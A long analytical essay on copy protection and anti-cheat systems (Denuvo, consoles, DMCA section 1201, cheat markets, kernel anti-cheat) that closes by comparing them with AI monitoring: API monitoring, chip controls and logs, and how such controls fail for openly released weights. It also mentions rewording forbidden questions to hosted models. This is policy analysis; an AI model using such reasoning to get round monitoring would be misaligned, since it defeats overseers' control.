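In 2002 four Microsoft engineers set out a general argument for why copy protection fails. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing programs to friends swapping discs. (Today the word more often means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

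1. Some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Together these mean that a protection has to stop everybody, because one unprotected copy can supply everyone else. The larger the audience, the harder that is. Suppose each buyer of a game has a one-in-a-million chance of removing its protection, and five million people buy it. The chance that none of them succeeds is

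(1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The other 4,999,999 buyers may have no idea how to remove the protection, but they don't need to know.

Biddle and his co-authors used the term "break once, break everywhere" for this weakness, in which knowledge gained from defeating one device or program works on all the others. A stronger system would make every owner work out how to defeat it from scratch. That helps more when each user has to defeat the protection on their own machine than it does with a film or a song, because anyone who defeats a single player can release a copy that will play anywhere.

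The conclusion depends on how quickly copies travel. Even weak protection would be highly effective if people could share only within isolated groups of friends, but even sophisticated protection would be useless if everyone could get every work instantly. The engineers expected legal action to continue damaging services with a central search index, as it had damaged the music-sharing service Napster, but they expected sharing among friends not to decline.

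They also gave publishers commercial advice. A protected song is less useful to its buyer than a free copy without restrictions, so a seller would probably earn more by dropping the protection and competing on convenience and price. This was surprising advice from Microsoft employees, because the company was building such protection into its own media player. They noted that the opinions were theirs alone.

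The argument implies that protection will fail, but not when. The first assumption holds whether a copy leaks after an hour or after two years, although the difference would matter a great deal to a publisher. The engineers noted that existing systems typically lasted for months or years, but mostly because they guarded material that few people wanted or that was already available unprotected. How long a protection lasts therefore reflects demand for the material as well as the quality of the protection.

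### Film and music

DVDs show how much the life of copy protection depends on demand for copying. The first DVDs, sold in 1996, were encrypted, and a free program that removed the encryption appeared in October 1999. For most of those three years, few people had the disk space or internet connection to share a film. Biddle and colleagues observed that the protection was broken very soon after sharing video became practical. The code then spread across websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although distributing it was in principle a crime under US law.

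DVDs nevertheless sold extremely well for years afterwards. In 2002, downloading a film took great determination, while renting one cost a few dollars. High-definition discs followed in 2006, with a more advanced system that let the industry stop compromised players from playing future releases. People were copying some of these discs before the end of that year.

Music companies started from a worse position because ordinary CDs had no copy protection. Sony BMG tried to add it in 2005 by selling CDs that installed hidden copy-control software on customers' Windows computers. The security researcher Mark Russinovich found the software on his own computer and published his findings on October 31. Within two weeks, criminals were using the software's hiding mechanism to conceal malicious programs. Sony BMG recalled the discs, but customers had already bought about two million. In 2007 it agreed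 with the US Federal Trade Commission to pay up to $150 to anyone whose computer was damaged.

That protection caused problems only for people who had paid for the music, because illegal downloads of the same album installed nothing.

Online music shops then abandoned DRM within about two years. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, pointed out in February 2007 that the industry had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs online in the previous year, and more than 20 billion on unprotected CDs. Protecting less than a tenth of the songs sold could not keep music off file-sharing networks. EMI began selling unprotected songs through Apple that spring, Amazon opened a shop without DRM in September, and Apple removed DRM from the rest of its music catalogue in 2009.

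This was roughly what the darknet paper had recommended, but the industry recovered for other reasons besides convenience. Anderson describes a move from files and discs to streaming, where the seller only has to manage subscriptions. In 2008 he suggested that delivering software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, since customers cannot buy the software, keep an old version or use it offline. Most of the software industry has since adopted that model. Streamed films still reach pirate sites, because the picture has to reach the viewer's screen, but nobody can copy software this way when it runs on the seller's computers.

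### Denuvo

Large single-player games, like downloaded models, run on the customer's own computer. Since 2014 the best-known protection for them on PCs has been Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. It ties each copy of a game to a particular computer and repeatedly checks that nobody has altered the game.

Denuvo's sales director, Elmar Fischer, said the software was meant to protect initial sales, so it needed to work for only a few weeks (cited in Kaczmarek, 2019). By that standard it did well for most of its first decade. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, and its dates are approximate.

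| Period | How long the protection held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month for the first version |
| 2016–2017 | About a year and a half for its successor, until copies on release day became normal again |
| 2018–2019 | Weeks or months for each game, until a full break in 2019 |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed protected, and the others usually fell long after release |
| Early 2026 | Hours for some new games |

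Copy protection had gaps even in its good periods. In October 2016, for example, TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Says It's Still Winning the War Against Games Pirates* described Denuvo as having gone from practically uncrackable to slightly vulnerable in a few months.

The long quiet period after 2020 came about partly because so few people could remove Denuvo. The work took rare skill, patience and free time, usually for no pay, and apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were doing it regularly. Cracking had depended on very few people before then too. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) credited much of the work to a single person, Voksi, who openly admitted to a grudge against the company. Almost none of the millions of people who wanted these games without paying could remove the protection, and each success took weeks of work on one game.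 The darknet argument assumes that a large audience will always include somebody able and willing to do this.

That changed in December 2025, when a group called MKDev published a new kind of bypass for *Persona 5 Royal*. A bypass avoids a game's protection without removing it, as a traditional crack would. Other people soon applied the group's research to more games. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted one hour after release, and a bypassed copy of *Pragmata* appeared two days before its official launch. In April 2026, PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reported that every Denuvo game outside virtual reality had been cracked or bypassed.

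PCGamesN was relying on a piracy forum, and "in some form" includes the bypass as well as clean cracks. To use the bypass, players had to switch off important Windows security features and give software by anonymous developers deep access to their computers. Some established distributors of pirated games refused to carry it until its makers had reduced the danger. So for several months anyone could in principle get round Denuvo, but the risk gave cautious people a reason not to. The clean cracks by voices38 carried no such risk, which helped make them popular.

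Irdeto said at the end of March that it was preparing stronger versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down. In late April, Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* described an apparent response. Some games from the publisher 2K, including *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, would reportedly no longer start if the computer had been offline for 14 days. Previously, many players could stay offline for months if they did not change their hardware. The report came from a developer of the bypass, who had an interest in making Denuvo look bad. He argued that the change would not affect pirates and would mostly inconvenience buyers without a reliable internet connection.

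Paying customers already had other complaints. A game could count a change to the computer as a new machine and lock the owner out for 24 hours after too many changes. Some *Pragmata* players on Linux hit this limit by updating the software that lets Windows games run on Linux. Many customers also blame Denuvo for making games slower or less smooth, which the company disputes. If Denuvo's activation servers close, games that still depend on them will stop working for everyone who bought them, while pirated versions without Denuvo will continue to run.

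Traditional cracking also sped up. Notebookcheck reported that six games were cracked in about 24 hours on September 5 and 6, 2026, five of them by voices38. Several of the six were years old, so their publishers had already received most of the benefit they paid for.

### What a delay is worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, has estimated that benefit by studying 86 games with Denuvo that appeared on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

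Simply comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games could be misleading, because crackers might target the most popular games first. Volckmann therefore checked whether anything about a game predicted how soon it would be cracked, and according to heise's *Games*, neither price nor user ratings did. He concluded that the timing was close to random, which lets a researcher treat it somewhat like an experiment. Sales of games that kept their protection show roughly how the cracked games would have sold without the crack.

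| When the protection failed | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Very soon after release | About 20% |
| Later in the first 12 weeks | Smaller with each week that passed |
| After 12 weeks or more | Close to zero |

Across the sample, Denuvo protected an estimated mean of 15% and median of 20% of total revenue. For a game that would otherwise earn $100 million, a pirated copy available at launch would reduce revenue by about $20 million.

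The loss shrinks because games earn most of their money early. In simplified form,

share of revenue lost = drop in sales after the crack × share of revenue still to come

Suppose a crack cuts later sales by a quarter. If it appears when 80% of the game's revenue is still to come, the publisher loses 20% of the total. If only 4% is still to come, the loss is 1%, and the publisher might do better to remove protection that customers dislike. Many publishers do this. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix are among those that use Denuvo at launch and remove it months later.

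These results contradict part of the darknet paper's commercial advice. For the first three months, the publishers of these games earned more with protection than they would have without it. After that, the engineers' case for dropping it looks sound.

The estimate may not apply to small or cheap games, because every game in the sample came from a publisher that thought Denuvo worth buying. Volckmann restricts his conclusion to games with small network effects, meaning those whose appeal does not depend much on how many other people play. He could test only the traits he had data on, and crackers may have chosen games for reasons not recorded in any dataset. He also could not count the customers who refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo.

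The sample also ends three years before the 2025 bypass. During the sample period, players who wanted a free copy did not know when, or whether, one would appear, and some probably gave up waiting and paid. If players come to expect a free copy on the first day, more of them may decide not to buy, and the loss from an early failure could be larger than 20%.

### Locked consoles

Game consoles are the best evidence that a company can control a machine in a customer's home. In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen of Microsoft said that people had modified every console before the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 to play pirated games, back to the first Atari. He claimed that those two had each been on sale for almost six years without anyone cracking them to enable piracy or cheating.

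He was right about his own company's console but overestimated Sony's. By early 2018, people were running pirated games on PlayStation 4s that still had old system software. Nintendo's Switch did worse, because about a year after its launch researchers disclosed a processor flaw that Nintendo could not fix in consoles it had already sold.

| Console | Launch | Time until owners could run pirated games |
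|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | A little over a year |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | About four years, on consoles with old software |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | No publicly known method for more than 12 years |

The Xbox One's copy protection has held far longer than Chen's six years. In 2024 a researcher found a way to run unapproved programs in one part of the system, but it did not unlock games, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, demonstrated an attack on the original 2013 model that Microsoft cannot fix with an update. Each user has to open their own console and alter its circuitry, so the attack cannot spread as a download. Microsoft had already stopped making the Xbox One in 2020.

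Several things helped Microsoft. It designed the main chip with AMD specifically to resist attackers who have physical access to the console, a threat that makers of ordinary processors often exclude from their security guarantees. The design treats everything the chip reads from the disk or working memory as possibly tampered with. Microsoft also controlled the updates, and an owner who refused them to keep an old flaw would lose access to online play and many new games. It could also ban modified consoles from its network, which takes away much of what people buy a console for.

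Anderson explains that console makers have a strong reason to pay for good copy protection because they can sell the machine cheaply and recover the money from games. Buyers accept the protection because they get an inexpensive machine that works.

The Xbox One was probably also a less attractive target than most consoles. From 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a mode that ran their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it. Most of its big games also came out on Windows, where pirates could copy them more easily, while many Switch games were available nowhere else. The console that held longest therefore had both the strongest design and unusually weak demand for breaking it, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

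Still, the Xbox One is an exception to the expectation that any protection on a mass-market device will soon fail. Its protection required a purpose-built chip, a single company controlling the hardware and software, and an online service that owners wanted to keep using. An ordinary PC lacks this combination.

### What anti-circumvention law adds

A company can still sue when its copy protection fails. Anderson writes that IBM decided in 1969 to rely on the law alone to protect its software, because technical measures would burden customers without stopping clever thieves. Since 1998, US law has combined the two approaches by giving the technical measures themselves legal protection, under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

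Section 1201 of US copyright law has three main prohibitions. It bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it bans supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. It also bans tools for defeating measures that prevent copying, but not the act of defeating them. Someone can break section 1201 without making an illegal copy, and anyone injured by a violation can sue, even if they own none of the copyrights. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain is a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

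Denuvo needed that broad right to sue because it sells protection and does not own the games. On September 14, 2026, it filed a complaint in California accusing voices38 of circumventing its software on 26 games. It asked for damages and for an order against circumventing its product in any game, including future ones. Van der Sar believes this was the first time the company had sued a cracker in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The defendant replied on Reddit that all was fine and everything would continue as normal, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026).

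Denuvo did not know the defendant's identity, but it had linked a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts to the name the defendant used. In October the court allowed Denuvo to demand the account details from all three companies. By late November, Denuvo reported that this had not led it to a person.

| Company | What Denuvo received |
|---|---|
| Discord | One page for a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or internet address |
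| Reddit | Eleven legal objections and no data |
| Valve, which runs Steam | Records for all seven accounts, with differing billing names and traces in countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States |

Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that one of the Steam accounts was marked as deleted on the day the court approved the demands. Denuvo now wants to question email and internet providers, and is considering a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes. It has asked for time until March 15, according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). New cracks kept appearing, the latest a few days before Sobiraj's report.

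This result is discouraging for efforts to identify people after the fact. Voices38 had bought games, posted in public and used commercial services for at least a year, yet a company with lawyers and a court order has not been able to identify them. But the search is only a few months old, and the payment records may still help.

The lawsuit may have had more effect on people it did not name. Two weeks after Denuvo filed it, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group known for the new bypasses had shut down, and that a member had cited legal action as a concern. If that was the reason, the threat of a lawsuit stopped a group that Denuvo's software had failed to stop for most of the year. But the shutdown does not remove the files the group had already released or the research that other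 people can reuse.

Police have had quicker results when they knew where to look. In July 2018, weeks after Voksi's latest success against Denuvo, Bulgarian police raided him and seized his equipment following a complaint from the company. He stopped, but other people achieved a full break the following year, as the table above shows. Game companies have also used anti-circumvention law against businesses that sell cheats, which are easier to find because they must take payments from customers.

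### Exemptions and AI safety research

Without exceptions, Section 1201 would forbid much useful work. The Act itself exempts law enforcement, encryption research, some security testing and the analysis needed to make programs work together. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Current ones let people repair many devices they own, install unapproved apps on their phones and look for security flaws in good faith. Another, which could one day matter to Denuvo's customers, covers certain games that owners can no longer play because the publisher has shut down the server that approves each copy.

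These temporary exemptions cover only the act of circumvention and do not permit anyone to supply the tools for it. A person may therefore have a legal right to unlock a device but no lawful way to get the software to do it.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 so they could test generative AI models for bias, harmful outputs and similar faults, and share their methods. The existing exemption for security research did not clearly cover this work, because a biased answer is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

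The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian accepted the advice. The Register did not dispute the value of the research, but researchers had mostly described companies closing their accounts, limiting their requests or threatening to enforce terms of service. Those problems come from the companies' control of their own servers, so an exemption from section 1201 would not have solved them. It was also unclear whether cleverly wording a forbidden question to get a hosted model to answer it counts as circumvention.

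After the decision, a company can still shut out a researcher who is testing its model in good faith. The decision also shows that section 1201 has little to do with models anyone may download, because the law protects locks on access to copyrighted works, and a developer that publishes its weights has put no such lock on them.

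## What anti-cheat software has achieved in online games

Game companies have more ways to fight cheating than publishers had to fight copying, because someone who cheats in an online match has to connect to the company's server, while a pirated game can run without contacting its publisher. Companies have still not stopped cheating. Researchers found cheats on sale for every popular shooter they examined, and a single game can ban 100,000 accounts in a week. But stronger defences seem to make cheating more expensive and less reliable, and according to the companies' own figures, most matches are free of it.

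### The defender's tools

Most cheats for shooting games either show players where hidden opponents are or help them aim. Companies use several kinds of defence together.

Anti-cheat programs start by identifying the player. A player whose account is banned can open another one, so many programs also record serial numbers from parts of the computer, which lets the company ban the machine. Hardware bans work badly when people share machines. Riot Games, which makes *Valorant*, exempts internet cafés from them, and some Turkish cafés turned out to have cheats already installed. Koskinas, who works on Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, explained this in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* in January 2025.

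Integrity checks look for tampering by comparing the game's files and the parts loaded in memory with an unmodified version. To make these checks harder to fool, many companies run them in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can inspect almost everything else on the computer. Seven of the 11 games that Collins and colleagues tested in late 2023 had anti-cheat software in the kernel. Vanguard also started when the computer did, whether or not anyone was playing.

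Some games also set hardware requirements. *Battlefield 6*, published by Electronic Arts (EA), requires Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only with approved software, and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can help prove which software started.

The company can also judge behaviour on its own server, where players cannot alter the records. A player with implausibly accurate aim looks suspicious whatever the software on their computer reports, but so do very good players.

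Finally, the company has to decide when to ban. An instant ban shows cheat developers which change got them caught, so companies often wait and ban many accounts together. EA acknowledges in its *Battlefield 6* Season 3 update that waiting leaves cheaters in more matches. It now bans some accounts early, for instance when other players have reported them often enough.

### The market for cheats

Collins and colleagues studied 80 websites that sold cheats, most of them hosted in Europe and North America. The sites looked like ordinary online shops. They sold subscriptions for $10 to $240 a month and typically took bank cards. Many published customer reviews, and most had a status page listing which cheats were working. The researchers found no evidence of scams or malware on the popular sites, and suggest that sellers earn more from loyal customers than they could by defrauding them.

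The sellers publish no accounts, so the researchers estimated their income from web traffic:

monthly revenue = average price of a month's subscription × monthly visits × share of visits that lead to a sale

The revenue estimate assumes that 0.7% to 4% of visits to a cheat seller's site end in a purchase, a standard range for online shops. One site, Ring-1, charged $54 on average and had 115,353 visits a month, which gives revenue of about $44,000 to $249,000 a month. Across all 80 sites, the same method gives 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

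The top of the range is almost six times the bottom, and the whole difference comes from the assumed share of visits that end in a sale. That share may be too high, because customers who keep returning to check a status page add visits without adding sales. But court-ordered sales records suggest it may be too low. When the game company Bungie sued a seller called Veteran Cheats, the payment firm Stripe had to hand over records showing 5,848 sales of cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months. The model's upper limit for that period was 3,699, so actual sales were at least 58% higher.

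The researchers also compared the model's predictions with the number of customers in two sellers' chat groups. They quoted the same expected range for both, although one site had six times the traffic of the other. With the traffic figures in their table, the model predicts 1,382 to 7,899 customers for Sky Cheats and 218 to 1,244 for Cheat Army. The researchers counted 1,681 and 1,188, so both results still fit, though Cheat Army's is close to the upper limit.

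None of this covers Asian sites, private sales on forums or free cheats. The researchers were confident that the number of regular cheaters is higher than their upper figure for buyers.

### What stronger defences changed

Collins and colleagues compared the defences by running 14 tests on each of the 11 games, using programs they had written themselves. They ranked the games by how much tampering the anti-cheat software detected and how severely it responded. They then collected prices from 21 of the sites and followed the status pages of nine for 37 days to see how often cheats were working.

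| Game | Rank of its defence | Average share of time cheats were working | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1st | 50% | 17 |
| *Fortnite* | 2nd | 70% | 29 |
| *Battlefield 2042* | 3rd | 88% | 9 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | 8th | 72% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Joint 9th | 86% | 11 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 11th | 98% | 3 |

The price of cheats rose closely with the strength of a game's defence, with a correlation of 0.948 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Cheats for better-defended games also worked less of the time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats (−0.101).

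A correlation as high as 0.948 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 11 games. It doesn't prove that strong defences cause high prices, because companies may spend most on protecting the games whose players would pay most to cheat. The evidence on downtime is a little better, because some of the downtime followed particular updates. Half of the cheats the researchers were tracking for *The Finals* went offline within a day of one update. After another update a few days later, five went offline for two to seven days and then came back.

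The defences were less effective against a determined buyer than the averages suggest. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, sellers' status pages listed at least one cheat as working for the entire period, though some of these listings may have been optimistic. The better-defended games did not have noticeably fewer cheats on sale. A customer willing to pay and switch products could probably have kept cheating at *Valorant*, the best-defended game in the study.

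Higher prices should deter some people, but the study did not measure how many. Koskinas writes that most people do not bother to cheat against Vanguard, while those who persist will spend thousands of dollars on accounts and equipment. This is plausible, but it comes from the company that makes Vanguard. EA currently estimates that cheats cost an average of $20 to $150 a month, which is close to what the researchers found in 2023.

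### The companies' own figures

The figure that companies publish most often is the number of accounts they have banned. *PUBG: Battlegrounds* banned 102,674 accounts between November 16 and 22, 2026, 90,571 of them for cheating. The total for the week before was 49,828 (Kicevski, 2026, *PUBG*), and cheating is unlikely to have doubled in a week. Bans for cheating in *Arena Breakout: Infinite* barely changed, with 10,883 in two weeks, 14 more than in the previous two (Kicevski, 2026, *Arena Breakout*). As with AI providers' bans, these totals depend on how hard the company looked as well as on how many people broke the rules.

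EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) reports that Javelin, its anti-cheat program, blocked 26.7 million cheating attempts in a year across 20 games with 57.1 million players. One person may make many attempts, so this is not a count of the people who tried to cheat.

EA reports a more useful measure for *Battlefield 6*, the match infection rate. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for January defines it as the percentage of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. According to EA, the rate averaged about 2% in the week after the game's launch in October 2025. The table shows the rate and the number of blocked attempts for six later months.

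| Month | Attempts blocked | Infection rate at start of month | At end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 580,389 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| January 2026 | 384,918 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| April 2026 | 168,568 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| May 2026 | 218,695 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| June 2026 | 226,592 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| September 2026 (new method) | 439,945 | 3.5% | 3.4% |

In December, EA blocked more than three times as many cheating attempts as in April, but cheaters affected a smaller share of matches. A fall in blocked attempts therefore does not mean that players are meeting fewer cheaters.

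A new defence can lose its effect quickly, as happened in May. EA had held back several new features until ranked matches began on May 12, and the infection rate fell from 5.61% on May 11 to 3.14% on May 19. Cheat developers then adapted, partly by exploiting an exception EA had made for honest players with faulty security chips. The rate was back above 5% by the end of the month and kept rising in June, while EA warned the remaining affected players to fix their machines.

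EA ended the exception on August 28. It said that 98.76% of players already met the requirement, and that most of the others were faking compliance or had some link to cheating or automated play. The match infection rate had already fallen to 2.89% by August 25, before the stricter rule began (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). It stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% throughout September (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*). The rate showed no obvious further improvement, although the rule may have prevented it from rising.

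The June and September rates are hard to compare because EA changed its method in between. It had found that players were reporting skilled opponents, especially those who fought from vehicles, which raised the rate. The new method excludes players who attract many reports over a long period but never trigger any other warning and repeatedly pass manual review.

PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raised the question of how a company can count cheaters it has not caught. EA includes players it only suspects, so its cheating rate is an estimate that depends on its judgement, and it revises the rate as evidence comes in. EA first put the rate for December 31 at 3.09% and later lowered it to 2.28%.

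Riot publishes a similar figure for *Valorant*. In January 2025 Koskinas said that fewer than 1% of ranked games worldwide had a cheater. A few weeks earlier the figure for Brazil had briefly reached 10%. The rise coincided almost exactly with Riot's holiday break, when the company released no updates for a few weeks. Even one of the strongest defences in the industry needed constant maintenance to keep cheating from spreading.

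These rates are not comparable between games, because a large match is more likely to include a cheater. If a share p of players cheat and they are spread randomly among matches of n players, then

share of matches with a cheater = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A *Valorant* match has 10 players, so if 1% of matches had a cheater, about 0.1% of players would be cheating. In 64-player *Battlefield 6* matches, a rate of 3.41% would mean that about 0.05% of players cheat. *Battlefield 6* could therefore have proportionally fewer cheaters than *Valorant*, even though a larger share of its matches have one.

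Outside researchers cannot check either company's figures without its match records. The closest thing to an independent measure is Collins and colleagues' estimate of the number of buyers, which is three years old and does not show how many matches those buyers spoiled.

### Suing the people who sell cheats

Cheating in a game is not a crime in most countries, although South Korea and China have laws against cheat software. Elsewhere, game companies have mostly sued cheat sellers for copyright infringement, with mixed results. In the early 1990s Nintendo lost a case over the Game Genie, a device that altered how its games played, because it contained none of Nintendo's code. Blizzard, the publisher of *World of Warcraft*, later lost its copyright claim in Germany against the cheat seller Bossland. Blizzard then sued in the United States, where Bossland did not defend itself, and won $8 million,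 after which Bossland closed.

Bungie has been the most persistent in suing cheat makers. It won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats after arguing that the cheat was an unauthorised adaptation of *Destiny 2*, and in 2023 it won cases against Veteran Cheats and Ring-1. A different judge dismissed the same argument in an early ruling about a cheat from Aim Junkies, because Bungie had not shown that the cheat was derived from its game.

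When Collins and colleagues checked in 2024, only Ring-1 among these four sellers still offered a cheat for *Destiny 2*, but all four were still selling cheats for other games. The lawsuits had apparently protected Bungie's game but done little to shrink the market, and the sellers could concentrate on games from companies that had not sued them.

Pressure outside court can work on businesses with a reputation to protect. EA complained to Collective Minds, which makes controller accessories that some players use to cheat. Material about EA's games then disappeared from the products' public websites and chat server.

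EA also keeps a list of cheat products, sellers and the communities around them. By April 2026, 116 of the 226 on the list had been offline long enough for EA to consider them inactive. New ones replaced some of them, and the number of active entries rose from 99 in April to 111 in the report for September. EA said that 107 of those 111 were having problems, but these could range from a warning that EA might detect a cheat to a complete shutdown.

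### Privacy and security objections

Software in the kernel can read private data, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* compares anti-cheat programs with CrowdStrike's security software, which also runs in the kernel and disrupted computers around the world when it failed in 2024. Anti-cheat software has had smaller problems. In August 2026, EA traced a rise in crashes to a conflict among its Javelin anti-cheat software, a test version of Windows and some processors' internal code.

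Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, examined how closely anti-cheat programs resemble rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in a computer and give an intruder control of it. They gave each program one point for each of seven properties:

- evading detection
- disguising its own code
- starting with the computer
- allowing remote control
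- sending information out
- manipulating network traffic
- being hard to remove

Any program with at least four points counted as rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat, from a company that runs competitive matches, scored five and Vanguard scored four. BattlEye scored three and Easy Anti-Cheat scored two. Flame, a real rootkit discovered in the Middle East in 2012, also scored five.

FACEIT's program and Flame received the same score, which shows the weakness of this method. It counts what a program does regardless of its purpose, and it weights every property equally. FACEIT's program got its point for being hard to remove mainly because the company had published no clear instructions for removing it. Anti-cheat companies also keep their methods secret, so much of the evidence comes from people who took the programs apart, including cheat developers.

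Some of the individual findings are more worrying than the totals. All four programs sent information about the player's computer to the company. Easy Anti-Cheat did so continuously, even for players nobody suspected of cheating. FACEIT told users to switch off a Windows feature that protects memory. Riot could disable or remove Vanguard remotely if someone found a serious flaw in it, but Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who hijacked this function could gain access to the kernel.

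EA replies that it needs kernel access to detect cheats that run outside the game. It adds that Javelin runs only while a protected game is open and removes itself once the player has uninstalled all such games. The tests by Collins and colleagues partly support the claim about kernel access, since the five best-defended games all used it. But *Overwatch 2* ranked sixth without it, above two games that used it. *Overwatch 2* banned accounts for less serious offences than other games did and required a new phone number for each account.

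Riot has partly addressed the objection that Vanguard is always running. Since June 2026, players have been able to set it to start only when they open one of Riot's games, according to *Riot Games' Vanguard Anti-Cheat Can Now Be Enabled Only While Playing* (Таран, 2026). Riot relies on an attestation report from Windows instead of constant monitoring. With this change, Vanguard would lose the point for starting with the computer on Dorner and Klausner's scale and fall below the threshold for a rootkit.

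Anti-cheat software can also harm honest players. EA says its false positive rate is below 1% but does not explain what the percentage refers to. If 1% of honest players were wrongly flagged, that could affect more than half a million of EA's 57.1 million players, but the number would be far smaller if the figure referred to bans. EA also blocks some programs that change how a keyboard or controller works, though it acknowledges that some players use them because of a disability. It directs those players to supported devices, such as the Xbox Adaptive Controller.

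### Control of the server

Players put up with all this because they cannot join a match otherwise. After Vanguard's design caused an outcry in 2020, Riot made the program more visible and easier to switch off. But anyone who wanted to play *Valorant* still had to run it, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*. EA similarly announced that *Battlefield 6* would not start on a computer without Secure Boot, according to TweakTown's *EA exposes staggering Battlefield 6 cheating attempts during beta weekend*. In the year to September 2026, more than 4.8 million players switched on Secure Boot after EA began requiring it for some games, and few organisations could persuade that many people to change a security setting on their own computers.

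A company can also set stricter requirements only for players it finds suspicious. Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT* describes requiring these players to turn on extra Windows security features before they can play again.

Control of the server also gives the company time to respond to a cheat it missed at first. It can study the cheat, ban the people who used it days earlier, and release an update that may stop it working. A game copy with its protection removed, by contrast, works permanently. The break-once problem is therefore much less severe for cheats, which helps explain why people rent them by the month. In 2024 the median *Valorant* cheater completed six games before being banned. Riot can also undo some of the harm, and in 2025 it began restoring the ranking points that honest players had lost to cheaters.

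The main limit on bans is that banned players come back. *Valorant* is free and almost anyone can open an account, so Koskinas concedes that no ban is permanent. He finds South Korea the most encouraging exception. Players there need a national identity number, so a banned cheater has to buy a new identity, and bans last much longer. However, every honest player has to prove who they are too. Identity checks also work only where they are required, and many cheaters from China avoid their country's checks by connecting to servers elsewhere in Asia.

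A company that controls only the server has no such leverage over someone who plays alone. Dorner and Klausner note that when Easy Anti-Cheat finds altered game files, it blocks the player from online matches but still allows offline play. This policy is sensible for a game, because someone who cheats offline doesn't spoil anyone else's match.

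## How far the two records apply to AI

The table compares copy protection and anti-cheat software with the three kinds of AI monitoring. The column on chip controls is based on an expiring licence, because a location check does not restrict how anyone uses a chip.

| | Copy protection on a single-player game | Anti-cheat software | API monitoring | Chip controls | Logs on a private device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
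| Does use need a server? | Rarely, after activation | Yes, for online matches | Yes | No, but the owner must renew the licence | No |
| Was the product released locked? | Yes | Yes | The provider never releases it | Only new chips built with the control | No |
| Does one break serve everyone? | Yes, once someone shares an unprotected copy | Yes, until the next update | Sometimes, until the provider responds | Yes for a flaw in the design, no for a physical attack on one chip | Yes, once someone shares a program without the log |
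| Can the defender update it? | Only for copies not yet cracked | Yes, and players must accept | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, if renewal requires it | Only if the user agrees |
| Can the defender exclude a user later? | Not from a cracked copy | Yes, but banned players return | Yes, but banned users return | Yes, by refusing renewal | No |
| What does one failure cost? | Up to about 20% of a game's revenue | Spoiled matches | Whatever that user does before a ban | Unlicensed use of one chip, or of every chip with the same design | A missing record |

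For an openly released model running offline, the first five answers all favour the user. The model needs no server and has no lock, anyone can share a modified version, updates are optional, and nobody can withdraw it. A failure could do no harm or lead to a serious attack, depending on who is using the model and what it can do.

### Weights without a lock

The history of copy protection mostly shows how long locks lasted. Game publishers that bought Denuvo paid for a few weeks of protection and often got them. An openly released model has no such period, because the developer publishes the weights in readable form. From the first day, its users are in the same position as players of a game that has already been cracked.

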